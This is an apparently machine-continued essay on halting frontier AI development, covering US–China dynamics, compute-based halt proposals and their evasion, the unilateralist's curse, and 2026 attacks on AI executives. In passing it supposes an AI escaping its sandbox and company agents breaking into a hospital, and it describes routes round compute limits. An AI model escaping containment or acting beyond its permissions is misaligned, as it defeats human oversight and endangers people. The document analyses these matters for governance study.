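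Others thought that Amodei should have gone further, or that his company was part of the problem. Greg Casar, who wants Congress to ban superintelligent AI outright, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better, though Amodei had asked for a law, only a milder one. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi made the more damaging argument that this also gives other companies a reason to speed up, which would make Anthropic one of the causes of the race it wants a way out of.

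### Two countries instead of two companies

A national law could solve the problem for companies within one country, because one government can inspect them all and fine any that cheat. But governments face the same problem with each other. If the United States and China both continue, both risk a disaster, but if only one pauses, the other may gain a commercial and military advantage. Each might therefore continue even if it would prefer a joint pause. No world regulator can fine either of them, so an agreement has to rely on inspections and on each side's threat to resume.

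Both governments have talked as if they were playing this game. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. A joint pause would also keep the second-place country in second place, so that country has more reason to refuse than B has in the example, where the two companies start out equal.

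America's lead gives it some room to stop alone. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, the United States could stop for two months and probably still be ahead when it resumed, though it would have lost between a sixth and a third of its lead. It could use such a pause to investigate a serious accident or repair its laboratories' security. A two-year pause would be longer than the lead Amodei estimates, and he opposes a full stop largely because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

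Rivals have verified each other's restraint before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union, despite deep distrust, agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors could count missiles because they are large physical objects, but software is much harder to count, so most plans for an international halt focus on the chips used to train AI.

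On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline. It could be valuable if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, because Chinese officials might otherwise take the accident for an attack. But the hotline doesn't limit training or allow anyone to inspect data centres, so it is at most a first step towards an agreement that would change either country's choice about whether to stop.

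### An international halt and the closing window

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how a halt could work if governments decided that further development was too dangerous. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt. States would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and use devices on the chips to detect forbidden training. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and each state would let other states check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose less than if AI were shut down altogether.

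The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a handful can run it afterwards. The finished model is also easy to copy, since the weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not currently prove to a rival that no copies remained. Barnett therefore thinks states would have to act before anyone trained such a model.

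A limit on computing also becomes less effective as researchers improve their methods, because they need less computing to reach the same level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or 28 at the fast one. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in an ordinary office. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and restrictions on research would have to slow the improvement in methods.

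Governments could also lose the option of a halt in other ways. Smugglers and ordinary buyers may spread chips to places that nobody is tracking. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, each too small to attract attention. A dangerous model may escape, or its developer may publish it. The economy may come to depend so heavily on constant progress in AI that no government dares to interrupt it. Some changes can be reversed, as when a state that refused inspections later accepts them, but nobody can recall a published model or erase knowledge of a better training method.

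Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how close those points of no return are. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways of monitoring training, require developers to report on their models' abilities, and talk to China. None of these measures would itself halt development, and most would also help a government that only wanted to slow it down.

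Barnett argues persuasively that some of the losses would be permanent, but he says less about how soon they will happen. He ranks the dangers by judgement and gives no dates or probabilities. His range for the improvement in methods is so wide that a limit on computing might last for many years or hardly any time. That uncertainty is a reason to start with measures that impose little burden, such as reporting and chip records, which would be worth having even if the danger were distant.

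Other measures would shift power between countries even if no halt followed. Barnett suggests that new chips should work only if they can securely confirm their location. Whoever ran that system might be able to disable computers in other countries, making it an international kill switch. Foreign buyers would reasonably ask who could use it, for what reasons, and how a decision could be appealed. If they disliked the answers, they might start making their own chips, which could break up the concentrated chip industry that control depends on.

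### Deciding for people elsewhere

A government that stops its own developers is acting within its authority, even if people in other countries lose a service they rely on. Anthropic's foreign customers had no vote in the June order, but they also had no right to make the company keep selling Claude Fable 5. A longer halt could harm them much more. If Amodei is right that AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, a delay imposed by Washington would mean that some patients in India and Nigeria die before the cures arrive.

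A country that continues developing AI also decides for people elsewhere. An accident at an American laboratory could harm people worldwide, only about 4% of whom live in the United States. Foreigners have no say either way, but countries usually have a stronger duty not to harm their neighbours than to supply them with useful products. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible, ruling that a state may not let people use its territory to cause serious injury of that kind in another country. The same principle would give other countries grounds to demand that the United States control its laboratories, but it would be less useful as a remedy, since the tribunal awarded compensation after the damage had happened.

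A country has a much weaker claim to stop AI development beyond its borders. It can refuse to sell its own chips, much as a company can withdraw its own product, but using force is different. Barnett accepts that states might have to disrupt AI development by military means in extreme cases. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, American voters could hold their president to account, but the people living beside the data centre could not. To them, the United States would be self-appointed, like a private saboteur.

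International law already has a procedure for such cases, though a poor one. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. A training run, however dangerous, is not an armed attack. The council could authorise action against a small country's AI programme, but the United States and China, which have the two largest programmes, can each veto action against their own.

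A treaty would have a better claim to legitimacy, because each government that joined would have agreed to the limits and inspections. Barnett expects one to start with an agreement between the United States and China, which would then bring in their allies. That is probably the most practical way to begin, but the two countries contain only about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese government does not face competitive elections. If they set the limit themselves and pressed other countries to accept it, they would be deciding for billions of people who had no part in the choice. Other countries would have more reason to comply if they could vote on the limit, take part in the inspections, and use the models that remained legal.

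## Why are decisions by people acting alone more likely to be mistaken?

Negotiating a treaty can take years, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone before then may be tempted to stop it alone. Whether or not that person has the right to decide for others, there is a statistical reason to distrust the decision, even if they are honest, careful and free of self-interest. When many such people could each take a drastic step, the one who takes it is usually the one who most overestimates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

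One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint made no difference, because one release was enough.

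### How the curse works

Suppose N people could each take some action that affects everybody, such as disabling a data centre. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each will act if the action seems to do more good than harm. None of them knows the action's true value, so each estimates it with some random error. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

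If each of N people has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, each holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 means it makes no difference. If errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one point of the truth. A person approves the action only if they overestimate its value by more than one point, which happens about 16% of the time. But if five people can each act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten people it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

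The outcome gets worse in a larger group, even though nobody is more careless than before, because it depends on the highest estimate. Among five people, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 points above the truth, which is enough to make a harmful action look slightly good. The average of everyone's estimates, however, gets closer to the truth as the group grows.

Far more people could commit sabotage than could make most decisions about AI. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, but thousands of people could set fire to an office. Suppose 10,000 people fear an AI catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help. The chance that at least one will is 63%, so even an almost entirely peaceful movement could easily produce an attacker.

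Real people seem to make this mistake. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether it would serve that goal. People often imposed the event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

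Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked the idea of being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. The heads of frontier developers are in roughly that position, but a would-be saboteur is one of thousands who could act.

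### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. If the five people in the example acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of the harmful action would fall from 58% to about 1%. But sharing takes time, and people may not know who else is facing the same choice. Sometimes the information is dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a weapon. People planning sabotage also risk arrest if they consult the outsiders most likely to talk them out of it.

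People who cannot consult each other can instead require a more favorable estimate before they act. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overrated it most. Someone who could act alone should likewise ask what they would believe if everyone else had decided against acting, because their own choice changes the outcome only in that case.

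Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious people should be, assuming that good and bad opportunities are equally common and that everyone follows the same rule. With two people, each should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54, and with four, only if they estimate it at above 1. With four people, this rule would reduce the chance that someone mistakenly takes an action worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, while an action worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time. But people can seldom put a number on the value of stopping an AI system, or count how many others are considering it.

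The remaining remedy is to let a group or an institution decide. People can still believe the decision is wrong as long as they comply with it, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If five people agreed that only the tallest could act, only that person would have a 16% chance of making the mistake, instead of all five having that chance.

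The table compares several rules for five people, using the same assumptions about their errors.

| Rule | An action worth −1 goes ahead | An action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. They were stopping their own work, as a company does when it pauses its own model.

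A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Including only those able to take the action leaves out the people the action would affect and anyone who chose not to acquire the ability because the project seemed like a bad idea. For example, a vote among frontier developers on whether to build more powerful AI would exclude nearly everyone who bears the risk, as well as the researchers who refused to take part. This is a good reason to give the decision to a public body.

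### When the assumptions fail

People who read the same forums and trust the same experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two people in the group of five have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action falls from 58% to 41%, because their estimates vary less. But the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 3% to 11%. If their errors were identical, five people would be as likely to make the mistake as one person under either rule. Agreement within a secretive group is therefore weak evidence that its members are right, and so is agreement on a company's board if all the directors rely on the same chief executive for information.

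The model also assumes that everyone is equally well informed. An engineer who has watched an AI escape from its sandbox knows more than her colleagues, and a vote among people who had not seen it could easily go wrong. A majority improves on its members only if they are right more often than not. If each of five voters had a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 68% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that it may be impossible to inform the other voters without doing the harm in question, as with a secret recipe for a virus. These problems are a stronger reason to give informed people a quick way to reach someone with authority than for them to act alone, because nearly everyone who acts alone believes they know better.

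Whether people can undo an action matters even more. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which either of two people can approve a project with organisations in which both must. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. A second approval is more useful when bad projects are common, or when they lose more than good ones gain.

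Their reasoning supports letting many people make a cheap, temporary stop. Suppose five people at a company monitor each test of a new model, and one test in twenty is dangerous. Each monitor recognises a dangerous test 84% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 16% of the time. A needless stop costs $100,000, and a missed danger costs $100 million. If any one monitor can stop the test, mistakes cost an average of about $55,000 per test, nearly all of it from needless stops. If three must agree, the average is about $158,000, nearly all of it from missed dangers. If a missed danger cost only $10 million, requiring three would be cheaper, at about $18,000. OpenAI's new rule of pausing first after the most severe alerts makes sense for the same reason.

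Someone who expects human extinction could use this arithmetic to defend sabotage, arguing that many needless attacks on laboratories are better than missing a danger that would kill everyone. The calculation is valid, but it depends on estimates of the danger and of how much an attack would reduce it. Both estimates contain errors, and the person who attacks has probably overestimated both. Wrecking one company's computers also prevents much less than the attacker hopes, because the company's rivals would carry on.

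The last assumption is that everyone means well. Someone with money or fame at stake may act even when they know it is bad for others, so self-interest makes harmful actions more likely than the formula predicts. Self-interest also weakens the case for deference. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses do not defer to each other. Similarly, a norm against acting alone could help AI companies hide a danger by discouraging employees from reporting it.

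### Mavericks who were right

Many people in history have done good by defying the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed their advice in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that fear of punishment and the habit of conforming already hold most people back, so a further rule against acting alone would mainly slow progress.

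Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also suggest widening the imagined vote to include the public, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish. But they accept that the curse may have been useful when people were too obedient, because it offset that bias. Whether a society needs more or less independent action depends on how strongly it already discourages such action, which the formula does not measure.

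The examples also differ from a private shutdown of AI. Ellsberg gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others. Petrov was on duty, and it was his job to judge the warning. Tubman is the hardest case, because she broke the law and directly imposed an outcome on slaveholders. But the model does not fit her well, because it assumes that people share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, and she and the slaveholders did not share one. The law she broke also denied the people she freed any say.

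### The most optimistic developer

The same formula applies to AI companies. Suppose five companies could build a new kind of model, and its true value to the world is −1. Even if all five are well-meaning and each has only a 16% chance of wrongly judging the model beneficial, there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. The outcome for the public therefore depends on the most optimistic company's judgment.

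Real developers probably do worse than this, because they are also competing for money. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that believes its rivals are less careful may also feel a moral duty to build advanced AI first. If several developers believe this about each other, they all speed up and the total risk rises.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but it continued without him.

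Existing institutions often protect society from this kind of error. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. Ten years later, American law still doesn't require a frontier model to pass anything like a drug trial before release, so a developer has less excuse for trusting someone else to catch its mistakes.

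### Too many vetoes

Letting any single party block a decision creates the opposite problem, because one party's mistake can then prevent a good action. Suppose a joint pause would be worth +1 to the world but works only if all five leading developers join. If each has an 84% chance of judging it correctly, the chance that all five agree is only 42%. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem in the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A pause that needs every developer's consent will fail too often, even if none of them is selfish. A law that binds all of them avoids this because it needs only a majority in a legislature.

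Governments can also give many people the power to order a shutdown. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency order the emergency shutdown of an AI service. If ten agency heads independently assessed the same harmless service, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would shut it down. The true figure is probably much lower, because the law requires imminent harm to people and most agencies would leave AI to others. But a mistaken shutdown would be less likely if only one official were responsible for the decision.

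Requiring both a company and a regulator to approve a new model would lead to fewer dangerous releases but more needless delays. If their errors were independent, a release worth −1 would go ahead 2.5% of the time, compared with 16% if the company decided alone. A release worth +1 would go ahead 71% of the time instead of 84%. The regulator gets much of its information from the company, so their errors would overlap and the improvement would be smaller. Each extra approval also takes time, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) lists delay among the familiar costs of deciding by committee.

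Giving the decision to a government or board can reduce mistakes even if those in charge are not wise. Five careful people who could each act alone would take the harmful action 58% of the time, so an official who got such questions wrong half the time would still do slightly better. But that official would do far worse than any one of the five would as the sole decision-maker, or than the five would by majority vote. An official whose bias makes the same error likely in every case can do even worse. Citizens therefore have reason to want a shared procedure even when they think little of those in charge, and to want it to include evidence, review and appeal. Deferring to national governments also leaves the curse in place between countries, because the government most optimistic about a dangerous technology is the most likely to permit it.

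## What have people who acted on their own done, and what followed?

Few of the people who want AI stopped have used force. Within four days in April 2026, however, attackers targeted the homes of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. Nobody died, and there is no sign that either attack halted work on AI. Neither case has led to a known conviction. The man accused of attacking Altman's home has pleaded not guilty, and nobody had been arrested for the Indianapolis shooting by late October.

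### The attacks and threats

Stop AI, a protest group that has blocked the doors of AI companies and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, announced in November 2025 that one of its co-founders had renounced non-violence and had assaulted another member for refusing him access to the group's money. Members feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees, so they warned the police and the companies. He then disappeared. *Wired* reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff on 21 November to stay inside their offices. The assault is the group's accusation, and an attack on employees was only something members feared. Like him, the members had no public authority, but they reported the danger to the police instead of dealing with it themselves.

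Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026 and setting a gate alight. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reported no injuries at either place. The federal complaint alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Officials allege that he acted out of hatred of AI and a belief that it could cause human extinction.

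California charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and with attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. Together the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts firebombs as firearms.

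The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said the defendant had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted in "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over, Courthouse News reported. Ward replied that prosecutors weren't entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

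On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge orders treatment and may later dismiss the charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defence was not pursuing diversion at that stage. Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

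The dispute about his state of mind affects what anyone can learn from the case. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted, which would make it a deliberate attempt to impose an outcome by force. If the defence is right, the case is much weaker evidence of what fear of AI leads people to do. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone who is seriously ill can still plan an attack and have a political motive.

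In Indianapolis, someone fired at the front door of councillor Ron Gibson's house on 6 April while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and left a note opposing data centres. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in his district. Gibson supported the project, but residents had objected to its demand for water and electricity and the pollution it might cause. The police described the shooting as targeted and the FBI joined the investigation, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

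If the note reflects the attacker's purpose, the Indianapolis shooting was an attempt to overrule a public decision. A public body had approved the rezoning, and voters could have removed Gibson at the next election. No public body had ruled on OpenAI's work, and killing Altman would not have stopped that work, because the company would have kept its models, computers and staff.

### How large is the threat?

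In October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assessed the record in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). The report defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. It classifies both April attacks as terrorism but finds no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no copycat campaign, as Exame reported.

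The classification is provisional in both cases because the definition requires an intention to kill. Moreno-Gama's lawyer denies such an intention, and in Indianapolis researchers have to infer the attacker's intention from the shots and the note. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, also cautions that no court has proven the allegations. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* adds that two incidents do not amount to a unified movement.

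Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, sees more of a pattern than McCabe does. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), published that May, described this extremism as an emerging driver of terrorism that was consolidating across Europe and North America. His timeline begins with an arson attack on a construction site in November 2025, which he attributes to a cell of insurrectionary anarchists. The two reach different conclusions partly because McCabe is concerned with AI as a motive for terrorism in the United States, while Lubrano includes sabotage by people who oppose technology in general. Someone who wants to dismantle industrial society would attack a data centre even if every model inside it were harmless, so these attacks are poor evidence of what fear of AI leads people to do.

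GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from a research network on extremism and technology, distinguishes extremists who mainly want to destroy a technology, or the industrial system as a whole, from those who belong to existing movements and adopt complaints about technology for their own purposes. CSIS gives examples of the second group from Michigan and Texas, where white supremacists have attached antisemitic messages to campaigns against data centres. People with ordinary objections to a local building project may therefore end up at the same protest as extremists whose aims they do not share.

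Damage to property is much more common than attacks on people, though its connection to AI is often weak. By early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates, according to CSIS. A *Guardian* investigation in July counted at least 33 apparent protests against the company's cameras in 23 states, including some in which people only covered the lens. The Washington Examiner's *They're firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cited that count and the arrest of a congressional candidate in Tennessee, whom police accuse of shooting at four number-plate readers. His motive is unknown. Many people who damage such cameras presumably object to police surveillance, and would do so just as much if a human officer read the plates.

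Peaceful opposition is far more common than violence. The Soufan Center (2026) cited figures from the research firm Data Center Watch showing that hundreds of local groups in 42 states were opposing data centres by the end of 2025. The centre warned that the issue could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who support the projects. That is a reasonable concern after the shooting in Indianapolis, but one attack by an unidentified person is almost no evidence about hundreds of groups.

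GNET also cites a survey study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association is not a sound basis for predicting attacks. The fear may not cause the support, because a general distrust of society could produce both, and approving of violence in a questionnaire is much easier than committing it.

CSIS thinks the number of Americans who fear AI matters less than whether some of them come to see violence as acceptable. People can come to see it that way when they lose faith in peaceful methods. CSIS gives the example of the African National Congress, some of whose members formed an armed wing in 1961 after police had shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation. The comparison fits American opponents of AI badly, because South Africa denied most of its people the vote, while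 Americans who want AI stopped can vote, sue and organise. Members of Congress have already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

English textile workers known as the Luddites destroyed machines in the nineteenth century to protect their jobs and wages, but the Cold War movement against nuclear technology remained mostly peaceful. CSIS therefore does not think resistance to a new technology inevitably leads to terrorism. It would be more worried if attackers began to coordinate, copy earlier methods or win open support from organised groups.

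### What followed

Organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. None of his roughly 34 messages there explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as ambiguous. Discord banned him after his arrest, Newsmax reported. Moderators can remove threats, but a few dozen messages may give them little to act on.

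The federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the case as an act of domestic terrorism. *Wired* obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence-sharing offices that show officials turning their attention more broadly to "anti-technology extremists". Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* warned that the threat could give an administration friendly to AI companies a convenient reason to watch people peacefully protesting against data centres.

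Officials have good reason to look for the next attacker, which means looking at some people who turn out to be harmless. But they risk treating opposition to AI as a warning sign in itself. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) discusses the danger of "over-securitising" legitimate concerns, which means handling a political disagreement as a security threat. CSIS similarly recommends protecting vulnerable people and buildings without assuming that peaceful opponents are becoming radicals. There is also a practical reason for restraint, because the warning about Stop AI's co-founder came from fellow activists, who might have kept quiet if they had expected the police to investigate all of them.

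None of this appears to have slowed AI development. OpenAI kept releasing models after the attack on its chief executive's home, and the year's pauses and withdrawals had other causes, such as the Hugging Face break-in and Amazon's warning about Fable 5. In Indianapolis, the commission had already approved the rezoning when the shooting happened.

Intimidation can also work without leaving public evidence. A councillor who votes against the next data centre out of fear may give another reason, and an engineer may leave a laboratory without saying why. Public evidence therefore can't prove that the attacks changed nothing. But frightening a few individuals falls far short of stopping a frontier developer, which can replace staff who leave.

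### Does violence advance a cause?

The best-known evidence comes from campaigns against governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns achieved their goals 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the difference mainly to participation. In their later book of the same name, the average non-violent campaign had more than 200,000 members, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. More people can join a march or a strike than an armed group, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

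These figures are hard to interpret because movements don't choose their methods at random. Some may turn to violence because they face especially brutal opponents, and would have failed whatever methods they used. Stephan and Chenoweth adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but no adjustment can fully remove this problem. Many campaigns they classed as non-violent also included some rioting. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), examined 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots made political liberalisation more likely. This is good reason to doubt that movements must be perfectly peaceful to succeed.

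Neither result gives someone acting alone against an AI company much reason to expect success, because a lone attacker has neither the numbers of a peaceful movement nor the strength of an army. Stephan and Chenoweth studied mass movements trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and the 26% success rate is for organised rebellions, many with thousands of fighters. The riots that Kadivar and Ketchley studied also involved crowds, in countries where people could not vote their rulers out.

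Research on terrorism covers cases closer to the April attacks, though the groups involved were still far larger. Max Abrahms, in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. They achieved 3 of their 42 policy goals, or about 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed. Abrahms argued that people who see attacks on civilians conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the attackers demand, and so see no point in concessions. Many of the groups had very ambitious goals, which would lower anyone's success rate. But stopping frontier AI is also an ambitious goal, and Altman and Gibson are both civilians.

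Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is more relevant to a democracy, because it measures how voters responded to Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow used the weather after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain keeps people off the streets, so it changed where riots happened for reasons unrelated to local politics. He estimated that the violent protests shifted the white vote towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points that November, probably enough to decide the election. News coverage of peaceful protests, especially those attacked by the police or white mobs, focused on civil rights, while coverage of violence by protesters focused on crime and disorder.

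This method works only if rain in April affected votes in November solely through the riots, which nobody can fully verify. Violence has had the opposite effect elsewhere. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. They found that both Black and white voters became more supportive of spending on public schools, and that the riot led more people to register as Democrats.

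Both studies concern large protests over an injustice that many voters already recognised. The April attacks were not part of a large protest, and few people would think that someone who firebombs a private house speaks for a community. Wasow's finding about news coverage probably applies to these attacks better than his vote estimates do. After the attack on Altman's home, officials talked about terrorism and lawyers about psychosis, and neither subject helps anyone judge whether frontier AI is dangerous.

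Some activists hope that extremists will make moderates look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group, which was more radical in some versions than in others. They supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

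*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reported the opposite effect in six earlier experiments. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. The two papers are compatible, because this one tested support for the movement that had used the tactics, while the other asked participants about a separate moderate group. The effect of an attack may therefore depend on whether the public can tell the attacker from others who share the worry. PauseAI had to explain the suspect's messages on its forum even though he had no role in the group, so people could easily associate him with it.

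These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a short description, not how they voted or whether laws changed, and few of the tactics described came close to attempted murder. Evidence from real armed groups gives less support to the idea that a radical flank helps a movement. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 non-violent campaigns, some of which took place alongside an armed one. On average, an armed group made no direct difference to whether the peaceful campaign succeeded, but it tended to reduce the number of people taking part.

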